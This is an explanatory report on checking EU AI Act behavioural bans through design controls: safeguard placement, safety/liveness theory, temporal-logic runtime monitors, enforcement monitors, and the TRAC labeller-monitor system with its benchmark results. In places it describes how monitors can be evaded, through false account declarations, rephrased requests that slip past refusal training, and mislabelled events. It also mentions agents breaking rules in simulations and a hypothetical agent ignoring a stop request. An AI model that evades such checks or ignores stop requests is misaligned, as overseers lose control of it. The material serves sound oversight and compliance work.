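# Turning behavioural bans on general-purpose AI into checkable design controls

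## What do bans on AI behaviour require of those who build general-purpose systems?

A behavioural ban is a rule that forbids certain actions by an AI system or certain uses of it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, contains ten such bans, and companies that develop AI publish similar ones. A ban like this is fairly easy to apply to a product with one job but much harder to apply to a general-purpose system, which can serve many purposes, because the company that builds the system does not know everywhere customers will use it.

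Suppose a company sells a general-purpose voice assistant. Customers use it to take notes, answer the phone and practise languages, and it can also tell fairly well whether a speaker sounds angry or bored. An employer subscribes, connects the assistant to the staff telephone lines and asks it for a weekly list of employees who sounded resentful. EU law forbids this use, so the employer is in breach. The company that built the assistant never advertised it for workplaces and may not know that this customer is an employer. It is unclear what the company should have built differently, or how anyone could test whether it had.

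### The bans in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act holds the list of forbidden practices. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) contain a table of the original eight (the Commission is the EU's executive body). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, added two more. The practices are:

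- using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with significant harm as the actual or likely result
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm
- scoring people on social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context
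- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces for law enforcement, outside a few narrow exceptions
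- generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent
- generating child sexual abuse material.

Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The eight original bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement by the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The two newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

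Developers' own rules overlap heavily with this list. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, bar customers from inferring an individual's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except where necessary for medical or safety reasons. They also bar customers from using the services to manipulate or deceive people. The rule on emotions closely follows Article 5, but the rule on manipulation is much broader because it requires neither distorted behaviour nor significant harm. A tester therefore has fewer elements to establish, but read literally, the rule would also cover harmless deception, such as asking ChatGPT for help with a surprise party.

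In a help page for customers, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI writes that it has "certain technical safeguards in place" and expects customers to stay within the law. The page tells customers what not to do, but it names none of the safeguards, so it doesn't help outsiders test them.

### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides responsibility for a system mainly between two parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission explains "authority" as responsibility for deciding to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. People who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

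The maker of the voice assistant is a provider and the employer is a deployer. The manager who types the request for the weekly list is neither, because employees who act under a company's control do not count separately from it. One company can hold both roles, as the maker would if it used the assistant in its own call centre.

Providers and deployers are each responsible for what they control. The provider decides what the model learns, which functions customers can reach and what the instructions contain. The deployer knows who is using the system, why, and what will happen to the result. The Commission wants each duty to fall on whoever in the supply chain is best placed to carry it out.

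Making either providers or deployers solely responsible would work badly. A provider responsible for every use would have to remove emotion inference for everyone or monitor all its customers closely. Removing it would also prevent lawful uses, such as the Commission's example of an autistic person using an emotion recognition system privately. If only deployers were responsible for misuse, a provider could sell a tool while fully expecting employers to use it on their staff.

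The two duties also differ in strictness. An employer that infers its workers' emotions breaks the ban whatever the provider's terms of use contain, and the Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a forbidden practice, foreseeable or not. A provider's duty to build in safeguards extends only to what it could reasonably foresee. (For real-time biometric identification the Act bans only the use, so supplying such a system does not in itself breach that ban.)

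### What the Commission expects of general-purpose providers

Paragraphs 39 to 41 of the guidelines deal with general-purpose systems. The Commission starts from the position that the bans cover every AI system, whether or not its provider intended it for a particular purpose, and whether customers use it directly or build it into something else.

The main duty, in paragraph 40, is that providers should not put a system on the market if it is reasonably likely to behave in a forbidden way or if customers are reasonably likely to use it directly in a forbidden way. The Commission expects providers to take "effective and verifiable measures" to build in safeguards against such behaviour and misuse, where the behaviour or misuse is reasonably foreseeable and the measures are feasible and proportionate for the system. Providers should also exclude forbidden uses in their terms and tell deployers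 what human oversight the system needs. Deployers should not bypass the provider's guardrails.

The Commission's example is a chatbot that manipulates its users in a way likely to cause significant harm. The measures it suggests include safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, user control and better instructions. These suit manipulation reasonably well, because the chatbot itself does the manipulating, in conversations that the provider can simulate before release. They suit emotion inference less well, because the same comment on the emotion in someone's voice can be lawful at home but unlawful in an office.

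In paragraph 41, the Commission concedes that a provider may have few options beyond instructions, information about human oversight and a restriction on the forbidden use when a ban depends on a very specific purpose. A footnote links this to five of the original eight bans: crime prediction, face scraping, emotion inference, biometric categorisation and real-time biometric identification. In the Commission's example, the provider of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions may not know where customers use the function or whether the medical or safety exception covers them. The provider may still exclude the forbidden use in its terms and explain the limits in its instructions, and the Commission expects it to act once it learns that a specific deployer is misusing the system. Monitoring may also be appropriate, depending on how the provider supplies the system and what information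 it has, but this must not become general monitoring of deployers' activities.

On the reading most favourable to the provider, the maker of the voice assistant might only need a clause in its contract, a page in its manual and someone to answer complaints in order to comply. This also gives providers a reason not to run checks, because their duty to act begins when they become aware of misuse, and they will be aware of less if they do not check. The Commission notes that a provider that operates the platform may learn of misuse through its own checks, but it does not require those checks in every case.

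The concession is probably narrower than that generous reading suggests. The Commission writes only that providers "may" have limited possibilities, and a provider that hosts its own system can often do more than the minimum. OpenAI, for example, states that it monitors and enforces its policies. A company that already screens its traffic for fraud and weapons development would struggle to argue that screening for emotion inference at work is infeasible in principle. It could still reasonably argue that the screen cannot tell whether the system is being used at work or at home.

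The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation and do not bind courts; only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. For seven of the eight older bans, the provider's duty to build in safeguards therefore rests on a non-binding reading of "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The eighth, on real-time biometric identification, covers only use. The legislators wrote a requirement of safeguards by providers into Article 5 itself only for the two bans of 2026. The Commission also insists that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment, as does *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. This is hard to reconcile with "verifiable", a word the Commission does not define in the passage. If the outcome depends on the facts of each case, a provider cannot verify in advance that it has complied with the ban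 as a whole, only that certain safeguards are in place and do what it claims.

### Where a safeguard can sit

A design control is a safeguard in a system or its conditions of supply whose presence and effect someone can test. It can be in the data, the training, the interface, the checks that run during use, or the terms of access. The European Parliament and Council list measures covering most of these places in a recital in the explanatory preamble to the Digital Omnibus: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output controls, runtime guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and detection of abuse. They wrote the list for the two bans of 2026, but most of it also applies to the voice assistant.

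| Place | Control for the voice assistant | What a tester can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Leave recordings with emotion labels out of the training set | The inventory of training data |
| Training | Train the model to decline requests to rate an employee's mood | How often it declines, over a fixed set of requests |
| Interface | Offer no function that returns an emotion score, or make customers declare their setting first | The list of functions and the sign-up form |
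| Runtime | Block emotion labels in sessions from workplace accounts | Logs of sessions, some with violations that the tester has planted |
| Access terms | Forbid the use by contract and suspend accounts after confirmed misuse | The contract and the record of reports and suspensions |

It is easier to check that each of these controls exists than that it works. A tester can find the contract clause in a minute without learning how many employers it deters. Leaving labelled recordings out of the training data may achieve little if the model learns what anger sounds like from ordinary speech. Whether refusal training works depends on how a request is worded, so an employer who asks which staff "need coaching on tone" might still get the list. Removing the function from the interface is more reliable, but it also takes the function away from the autistic user. The runtime block is the most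 precise of the five, but it works only if the system can identify which accounts belong to workplaces.

The controls a provider can use also depend on how it supplies the system. The AI Act covers systems whether customers reach them through a cloud service or programming interface, download them, or buy them inside a physical product. A provider that hosts the assistant can use all five places. Once customers run a downloaded copy on their own machines, the provider can no longer watch sessions or close accounts. It then has to rely mainly on the data and the training, whose effects a determined customer may be able to undo with further training. The Act's exclusion for free and open-source systems does not help such a provider, because it does not extend to systems that fall under Article 5.

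### What "checkable" demands

A control is checkable if it has a stated rule, observable evidence, a decision procedure and a known error rate.

The stated rule has to be specific enough that two testers would apply it the same way. "The assistant respects workers' privacy" is too vague. "The assistant returns no emotion label to a workplace account unless the account records a medical or safety reason" is much closer, although someone still has to define "emotion label".

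The evidence has to be something the tester can see, and that depends on who is testing. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI explains that some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour, to the intent behind training and to limits on deployment. One is a promise never to use system messages (instructions that the operator gives the model ahead of the user's own) to intentionally compromise objectivity in OpenAI's own products. Even if the promise is sincere, a person who sees only ChatGPT's answers cannot check it. An auditor with access to the system messages could check part of it, but would still have to judge whether any compromise was intentional.

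A decision procedure is a fixed way to get from the evidence to a verdict. It can be a syntactic check, which uses only the form of data or recorded fields and gives the same answer each time. It can also include a semantic judgement, which depends on what an output means, what it is for or what it does to a person. For example, a panel of three reviewers with written instructions and a majority vote is a decision procedure. A promise to "review concerning cases" doesn't qualify because it leaves open which cases count as concerning and who decides.

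The error rate has two parts: the violations that the check misses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant cases that it wrongly reports as violations. Both matter, and small percentages can mislead. Suppose the assistant handles a million sessions a day, 100 of which break the rule, and a check catches 95% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 95 real violations and about 10,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. A provider that suspended accounts on the strength of such alerts would punish mostly innocent customers. One that sent every alert to a human reviewer would need a lot of reviewers, and they would spend their days reading lawful conversations. (The numbers are invented, but rare violations in heavy traffic produce this pattern generally.)

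### Traces, events, predicates and monitors

Checks on a running system need a record to work from. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of a system, and an event is a single entry in it, such as a message, a database write or a tool call (a request from the model to another program). Here is a short trace from the employer's use of the voice assistant:

| Event | Time | Record |
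|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Session opens; account type: workplace; exception: none |
| 2 | 09:00:05 | Audio arrives; speaker: employee 17 |
| 3 | 09:14:40 | Tool call to voice analysis; requested output: emotion |
| 4 | 09:14:41 | Voice analysis returns emotion label: angry |
| 5 | 09:14:43 | Database write to staff reviews, employee 17 |

A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of an event. "This event opens a session for a workplace account" is true only of event 1, and "This event returns an emotion label" is true only of event 4. Formal rules are built from predicates like these. One such rule is that if a session belongs to a workplace account and records no exception, no event in it returns an emotion label.

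A monitor is a program that reads a trace as it unfolds and reports whether such a rule is satisfied, violated or still undecided. Event 1 shows that the rule restricts this session, but nothing has broken it yet, so the verdict is "undecided" and remains so through events 2 and 3. At event 4 the verdict becomes "violated", and nothing later in the session can change it. If the session had ended without an emotion label, the verdict would have been "satisfied".

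All of this is syntactic, and it works because the voice analysis tool puts its result in a field with a fixed name. Suppose event 4 were instead a written summary: "Employee 17 was short with two callers and may not be happy in the role." No field would contain an emotion label. Some component would have to make a semantic judgement about whether the summary states an inferred emotion before the monitor had a predicate to check.

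The monitor depends just as heavily on event 1, the entry "account type: workplace". The Commission accepts that a general-purpose provider may not have this information. If the assistant's maker relies on customers to declare their setting, an employer who selects "personal use" at sign-up makes the predicate false, and the monitor will report each of that employer's sessions as satisfied.

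## Which rules can a monitor check while a system runs?

The voice assistant's monitor could detect a violation because one event, the return of an emotion label, permanently broke the rule. Many sensible rules for AI systems can't be checked this way. No monitor can catch a running system breaking the rule "Pass every complaint to a human eventually", because the handover could still happen later. From the 1980s onwards, researchers developed the theory of which rules a monitor can check, and which it can enforce, for ordinary programs. The theory also applies to AI systems because it deals only with recorded events, whatever kind of program produced them.

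### Safety and liveness

A property is a set of traces. "The agent never deletes a file before the user confirms" is the set of all traces in which no deletion comes before a confirmation. A run complies if its trace is in the set, and a system complies if every trace it can produce is in the set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite and represents a run that stops, such as a chat that ends, by repeating its final state forever. This convention suits monitoring because a monitor has only the beginning of a trace and cannot determine how much is still to come.

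A safety property rules out some "bad thing". If a trace violates the property, there is a finite point in the trace after which every possible continuation violates it too. The deletion rule is a safety property because once the agent has deleted a file too early, nothing later in the session, including restoring a backup, can make the trace comply with the rule.

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, every finite beginning of a trace must have at least one continuation that satisfies the property. The complaint rule is a liveness property because a system could still pass on all its complaints later, however many it has ignored so far.

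"Safety" and "liveness" are technical terms, and neither depends on how much harm breaking a rule would do. "Never answer in French" is a safety property and "eventually alert the emergency services" is a liveness property, even though only breaking the second could endanger lives.

Many rules combine safety and liveness. For example, the rule "the coding agent works only on a test copy until a reviewer signs off" does so if it requires the reviewer to sign off eventually. The safety part is that the agent never touches the live system before the sign-off, and the liveness part is that the sign-off eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into one safety property and one liveness property, such that a trace has the original property exactly when it has both.

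To prove this, let S be the smallest safety property that contains a given property P. S consists of P plus any extra traces that violate P without the violation showing at any finite point. Let L be the set of all traces except those extra ones, so that P is exactly the intersection of S and L. L must also be a liveness property. Otherwise some finite beginning would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be extra traces. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the definition of S.

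The theorem means that every mixed rule has a safety part, whose violations a monitor can catch. But that part can be useless to a provider. The safety part of the complaint rule permits every trace, so a monitor checking it would never find a violation.

### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events. Its formulas combine predicates with "not" (¬), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and a few operators about time. A formula is true or false at each event in a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first event.

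| Formula | Reading | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p is true at the following event |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at this event or some later one |
| G p | always p | p is true at this event and every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at this event or some later one, and p is true at every event from this one up to that point |
| p W q | p unless q | p U q is true, or p is true forever |

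The complaint rule becomes G(c → F h), where c stands for "this event is a complaint" and h for "this event passes the open complaints to a human". The formula means that whenever an event is a complaint, a handover eventually follows.

Now take a shopping assistant and the rule "never recommend a sponsored product before disclosing the sponsorship". It needs two predicates:

- r: this event recommends a sponsored product
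- d: this event discloses the sponsorship

The formula **¬r W d** forbids a sponsored recommendation unless a disclosure has already been made. It uses W rather than U because U would also require a disclosure to happen, so an assistant that never recommended anything sponsored would be in breach unless it disclosed a sponsorship anyway. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, discusses a formula of nearly the same shape, "not p until init", for a program in which nothing bad should happen before a start-up function runs. That formula uses U, so it also requires the start-up function to run.

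Writing the formula also raises questions that the English sentence leaves open. Suppose one message recommends a hotel and discloses, in its last line, that the hotel paid for the placement. This complies with ¬r W d because r and d become true at the same event. A drafter who wants the disclosure in an earlier message needs a different formula, which requires ¬r to still hold at the event where d first becomes true. Another question is whether each sponsorship needs its own disclosure. With a single d, the assistant could disclose a hotel's payment and then recommend a sponsored airline without disclosing the airline's payment. Using a separate copy of the formula for each sponsor prevents this.

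Errors of this kind are probably common when software does the translating. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and enforce rules for agents, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This is only one benchmark, and planning languages differ from temporal logic, so the rate for temporal logic may be different. In either case, a grammatical formula can still express the wrong rule, and the monitor will then check that rule instead of the intended one.

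### Three verdicts and a three-state monitor

Bauer and colleagues give a formula one of three values after each event. The value is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if no continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. In the terms used for the voice assistant, these are "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided". Bauer and colleagues argue that two values would mislead, because a tester needs to distinguish a rule the system has definitely met from one it hasn't broken yet.

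A monitor for the sponsorship rule can be derived from the formula by a technique called formula progression: after each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The derivation starts from the fact that p W q is true at an event exactly if q is true there, or p is true there and p W q is true at the next event. For ¬r W d this leaves three cases:

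- If the event makes d true, the formula reduces to "true". Nothing remains to check.
- If the event makes r true and d false, both alternatives fail and the formula reduces to "false".
- If the event makes neither true, what remains is ¬r W d again, unchanged.

Only three formulas can ever turn up, so the monitor needs only three states. It starts in "undecided".

| Current state | Event with neither r nor d | Event with r but not d | Event with d |
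|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | Violated | Satisfied |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here is the monitor on two traces. They contain the same four events, with the last two in opposite order.

| Event | Compliant trace | Verdict | Violating trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a hotel arrives | Undecided | Request for a hotel arrives | Undecided |
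| 2 | Search tool returns four hotels | Undecided | Search tool returns four hotels | Undecided |
| 3 | Message discloses that the Hotel Miramar pays for placement (d) | Satisfied | Message recommends the Hotel Miramar (r) | Violated |
| 4 | Message recommends the Hotel Miramar (r) | Satisfied | Message discloses that the Hotel Miramar pays for placement (d) | Violated |

A check that only counted disclosures would pass both traces. The monitor distinguishes them at event 3, the earliest event at which any check could, and the late disclosure at event 4 does not change the verdict. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that once a monitor of this kind has reached "satisfied" or "violated", no further event can change the verdict. The monitor could therefore stop reading the session after event 3.

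Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, prove that formula progression gives the right verdict after every finite trace, with proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. The result depends on fully simplifying the rewritten formula at each step. For example, a weak simplifier will not reduce "the next event is a disclosure or the next event is not a disclosure" to "true", so the monitor will report "undecided" for one event too long. Full simplification can be slow, and in rare cases the formula grows exponentially. This seems to be a minor problem for typical rules. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a collection of real specifications, and almost all of the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

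If the assistant neither recommends nor discloses anything during a session, the verdict stays "undecided" to the end, which is unhelpful in a compliance report. The usual remedy is to record the session's closing as an event, e, and change the formula to ¬r W (d ∨ e). The verdict then becomes "satisfied" when the session closes without a sponsored recommendation. The voice assistant's monitor also needed a closing event to report "satisfied". This method works only if nothing can follow the closing event, so a session that a customer can reopen the next morning needs more care.

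### Rules that never yield a verdict

Under the definition that Bollig and Bauer and colleagues use, a property is monitorable if every finite beginning of a trace has some continuation that leads to a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated". If some beginning has no such continuation, the monitor may report "undecided" forever.

Every safety property is monitorable. If every continuation of a finite beginning of a trace complies, the verdict is already "satisfied". Otherwise, some continuation violates the property, and by the definition of safety that violation shows at some finite point. If that point has already passed, the verdict is already "violated". If not, the monitor would reach it by reading on along that continuation. The same argument, with satisfaction and violation swapped, covers co-safety properties, such as "tell the user the result at some point", where every satisfaction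 shows at a finite point.

The complaint rule, G(c → F h), fails the test completely. However a trace begins, even with a thousand open complaints, it will comply if the next event is a handover and no more complaints arrive. It will break the rule if another complaint comes and no handover ever follows. Both outcomes remain possible after every event, so a monitor can never reach a verdict. Amjad and colleagues use the same formula, with requests and acknowledgements in place of complaints and handovers, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it.

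| Rule | Formula | Verdicts a monitor can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Never reveal another customer's address | G ¬p | Violated |
| Tell the user the result at some point | F p | Satisfied |
| The second message names the company behind the service | X p | Satisfied or violated |
| Keep the recording light on throughout, or delete the recording at some point | G p ∨ F q | Satisfied |
| Pass every complaint to a human eventually | G(c → F h) | None |

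The recording rule is neither a safety rule nor a co-safety rule, but it is monitorable because a deletion at any time would settle whether the rule holds. So monitorable rules include somewhat more than the two main types.

Calling a rule monitorable means that a verdict always remains possible, but the monitor may never reach one. For the address rule, the only possible verdict is "violated", so the monitor stays undecided for as long as the assistant complies. Amjad and colleagues show that a monitor is guaranteed to reach a verdict on every trace only if the property is both safety and co-safety, like the rule about the second message. Most behavioural bans have the form "never do this", so a monitor can detect breaches but cannot certify that an open-ended run is free of them.

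There are two ways to make rules like the one on complaints more checkable. The first is to wait until the trace is complete. Dantas and colleagues define safety rules for agents over finite traces, since an agent's plan has a last step. If a session ends with a complaint still open, the system has broken the rule. This is useful for audits, but the verdict comes too late to help the customer. It also requires a real end, and there may not be one if an agent runs for months or carries open cases from one session to the next.

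The second is to let the monitor give provisional verdicts. Amjad and colleagues describe a version of the logic that adds "presumably true" and "presumably false" to the definite verdicts, depending on whether the rule would hold if the trace ended now. An open complaint would count as a presumed breach until someone handled it. An operator could reasonably show a provisional verdict on a dashboard. Suspending a customer's account over one would be harder to defend, since the next event may reverse it.

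### Deadlines

A more thorough fix is to change the rule. "When the user asks to stop, stop" has the same form as the complaint rule, G(s → F h), where s now means "the user asks to stop" and h means "the agent has stopped". This formula sets no deadline, so an agent that carries on for an hour after the request has not yet broken the rule.

Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property. Let each event be one whole turn, covering a user's message and everything the agent does in response. "When the user asks to stop, stop within one turn" becomes

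G(s → (h ∨ X h))

or, in words: at every turn, if the user asks to stop, the agent has stopped by the end of that turn or of the next. Bollig writes this kind of bounded "eventually" with a number D of allowed steps, and it is only an abbreviation for a chain of "now, or next, or the one after".

A violation now has a definite place in the trace. Suppose that at turn 7 a user asks a travel agent program to stop while it is making a booking, and it finishes the booking. The monitor moves from "no request open" to "request open", and the verdict is "undecided" in both states. If the agent has stopped at turn 8, the monitor returns to "no request open". If it books another flight instead, the verdict becomes "violated", and stopping at turn 9 does not change that. The monitor has no "satisfied" state because the user could always make another request.

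The new rule is stricter than the original. An agent that always meets the deadline satisfies both, but one that stops at turn 9 satisfies only the original. Passing the new rule is therefore good evidence of compliance with a ban that contains no number, but failing it doesn't settle whether the agent broke the ban. Someone also has to decide how many turns count as "promptly", and logicians have no special authority to do so.

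The choice of unit needs as much thought as the number. An agent may make forty tool calls in a single turn, so under the formula above it could book forty flights after the request and still comply. Counting tool calls would make more sense for such a system.

### From detecting violations to preventing them

A monitor that only observes events raises an alarm at event 3, after the customer has seen the undisclosed recommendation. To prevent that, the monitor has to sit between the system and the outside world and check each event before it takes effect.

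*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce at most safety properties if its only possible response is to halt the program. First, the monitor follows one run at a time, so it can enforce only rules that each run meets or breaks by itself. This excludes requirements that compare several runs, such as that secret data must not influence what an outsider can observe. Second, the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a forbidden beginning pass even if later events could put it right. Third, if the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many events. Together these conditions define a safety property.

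One of Schneider's example rules, that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, fits AI agents well. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it halts the program if it tries to send a message. An operator could use the same monitor on an agent with access to customer records, although it would also stop the agent from sending a harmless meeting invitation after it has read a record. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the intended one, and a monitor that blocks everything enforces every "never" rule. The test therefore has to include the false-alarm rate.

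A monitor that can only halt a system can't enforce every safety property. Suppose that a customer who asks for a human must get one within 60 seconds. The rule is broken at a definite moment, when the 60 seconds run out, but halting the assistant doesn't stop the clock. Schneider shows that this problem goes away if the limit is counted in execution steps. If the limit is three further messages, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the assistant after the third. The customer still doesn't get a human, because halting a system can't make it take the right action.

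The monitor also needs protection from the program it watches. Schneider requires that every relevant event pass through the monitor and that the program be unable to alter the monitor's state. These are ordinary engineering conditions, but a system that gives an agent broad permissions on the machine running its monitor would not meet them. Halting monitors are easy to combine, so a provider can enforce all the rules together by running a separate monitor for each.

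Monitors with more ways to respond can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule.

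For the sponsorship rule, an edit automaton could respond to an undisclosed recommendation by inserting a disclosure in front of it. In the violating trace, the customer would then receive the disclosure first and the recommendation second. A halting monitor would have enforced the rule too, but the customer would have lost the rest of the session. (Both step in at the last moment. Shields, which come later, look ahead to the point from which a violation can no longer be avoided.)

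Edit automata can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a program that takes any action must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that only observes can never detect a breach, because the audit might still come. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by suppressing every action while letting the program continue as if the actions had taken effect. When the audit comes, the automaton releases everything in order. If the audit never comes, it releases nothing, and a run with no actions complies with the rule.

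The technique works for every rule that Ligatti and colleagues call a renewal property, provided that the empty trace complies and a program can decide whether any given finite trace does. A rule is a renewal property if an endless trace complies exactly when it is compliant at infinitely many points along the way. At each of these points the monitor can release what it has held back, so a compliant run gets through in full. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are rules about transactions, such as "each batch of database changes ends with a recorded reason".

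The monitor still cannot enforce some rules. Suppose an agent must eventually close every support ticket it opens. If it always opens a new ticket before closing the previous one, every ticket eventually closes, but at least one is always open. The monitor would never find a compliant stage at which to release anything, so it would block a compliant agent forever.

A bigger limitation for AI systems is that many actions cannot be held back and released later. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that handles email, which cannot pretend to send a message, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send the message. A monitor can hold a single chatbot message or a batch of database writes while it runs its checks, but it cannot hold a ten-turn conversation until the end, because the user has to read each message before writing the next. If a rule on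 manipulation depends on how a conversation develops, the early messages will already have reached the user by the time a monitor can apply it.

### What the monitor takes as given

All these results assume that the predicates on each event already have the right truth values. The proofs are about as certain as anything in computer science, but they cover only the step from predicates to verdicts. They don't show that r is true of every message that recommends a sponsored product.

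Schneider points out that even the monitor for the file-reading rule captures the intended rule only if the predicate "send" becomes true whenever a message leaves the program. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An engineer can go through the code and list them, but nobody can list all the sentences that recommend a hotel, so some component or person has to decide for each message whether r and d are true.

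Labelling mistakes have lasting effects because the verdicts are permanent. Suppose the first message of a session contains the standard line "we work with trusted partners" and the labelling component counts it as a disclosure. The monitor reports "satisfied" at event 1 and checks no further recommendations in that session. Or suppose the component misses the recommendation at event 3 of the violating trace. The monitor stays "undecided" until the late disclosure at event 4, then gives a final verdict of "satisfied".

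## How is a ban split into events and judgements about meaning?

One way to check a ban is to pair a monitor with a labeller, a component that processes each event and determines which predicates are true of it. The labeller handles judgements about meaning, so the monitor only has to check the order and timing of events.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a system of this kind called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). TRAC needs only a language model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use it to check a model rented from another company.

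### How TRAC works

The labeller takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns the set of predicates that are true at the current step. It needs the history because the latest message is often not enough. For example, "I'd go with the second one" recommends a hotel only if an earlier message listed hotels. Alamdari and colleagues allow almost anything to serve as the labeller, including a classifier, a software test, a human reviewer or a language model that answers yes-or-no questions.

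TRAC repeats the same cycle at every step:

1. The AI system receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labeller lists the predicates that are now true.
3. The monitor updates the formula by formula progression, as in the sponsorship example.
4. The monitor reports "satisfied", "violated" or "undecided". If the formula has changed, it also saves the step number, the input and output, the labels and the remaining formula.

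Take the rule "pick something up and, at some later step, put something down", which in temporal logic is F(pickup ∧ X F putdown), where ∧ means "and". Here is how it changes over four steps of a robot's log:

| Event | Labels | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot looks around | None | F(pickup ∧ X F putdown) |
| Robot lifts a box | pickup | F putdown |
| Robot drives to the shelf | None | F putdown |
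| Robot sets the box down | putdown | Nothing more: "satisfied" |

After the robot lifts the box, it can satisfy the rule either by putting something down later or by making a new pickup followed by a putdown. Both include a later putdown, so the monitor can simplify the requirement to F putdown.

The saved record is useful in disputes. A suspended customer can see which message the verdict is based on and challenge one label, such as "this sentence recommends the hotel". When a language model judges a whole conversation at once, there may be no single step to challenge.

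### What the soundness proof assumes

Alamdari and colleagues prove that every "satisfied" or "violated" verdict from TRAC is correct if the labeller never assigns a false predicate and never omits a relevant true one. TRAC may still report "undecided" for too long if it doesn't fully simplify the formula.

The condition on the labeller is demanding. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study monitors that receive a damaged record, in which events may be missing, repeated, swapped or replaced. For some rules, some kinds of damage do not affect the verdict. Repeating an event never changes the verdict on the sponsorship rule, for example, but swapping two events can. A labelling error amounts to replacing one event with another, and no useful monitor can tolerate an unlimited number of these errors. They could turn any beginning of a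 trace into any other beginning of the same length, so a verdict that they could never change would not depend on the labels at all.

To keep one wrong label from affecting the rest of a session, Alamdari and colleagues built a variant that reports each definite verdict and then restarts with the original formula. This suits rules of the form "always …", but it changes the sponsorship rule. If the assistant discloses the Hotel Miramar's payment and recommends the hotel in its next message, the monitor reports "satisfied" at the disclosure and resets. It then reports "violated" at the recommendation because there has been no disclosure since the reset. A provider could reset the monitor only after violations, but then a false disclosure label would again keep it from reporting violations for the rest of the session.

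### Labelling single steps or judging whole logs

A simpler design would be to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English, and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC in three text-based simulations, in which language models acted as agents:

- a delivery puzzle with 20 packages, one truck and 27 rules, such as "deliver package 3 before package 2"
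- a cooking game with four rules, such as "if you take an item, examine it in the next step"
- a science laboratory with five rules, such as "measure the substance's temperature before you put it into a box".

The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. Some judges received only the log and the rules, some also received examples of violations, and some received the examples and the correct label for every step as well. TRAC used a language model only to label single steps. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings it reports.

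TRAC scored highest in all three simulations. With a small model used only to label steps, it did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more expensive model, acting as a judge. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably improve their results, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising each one.

The labelling itself was accurate in two of the simulations. These are the shares of labels that four of the six tested models got right:

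| Labelling model | Deliveries | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

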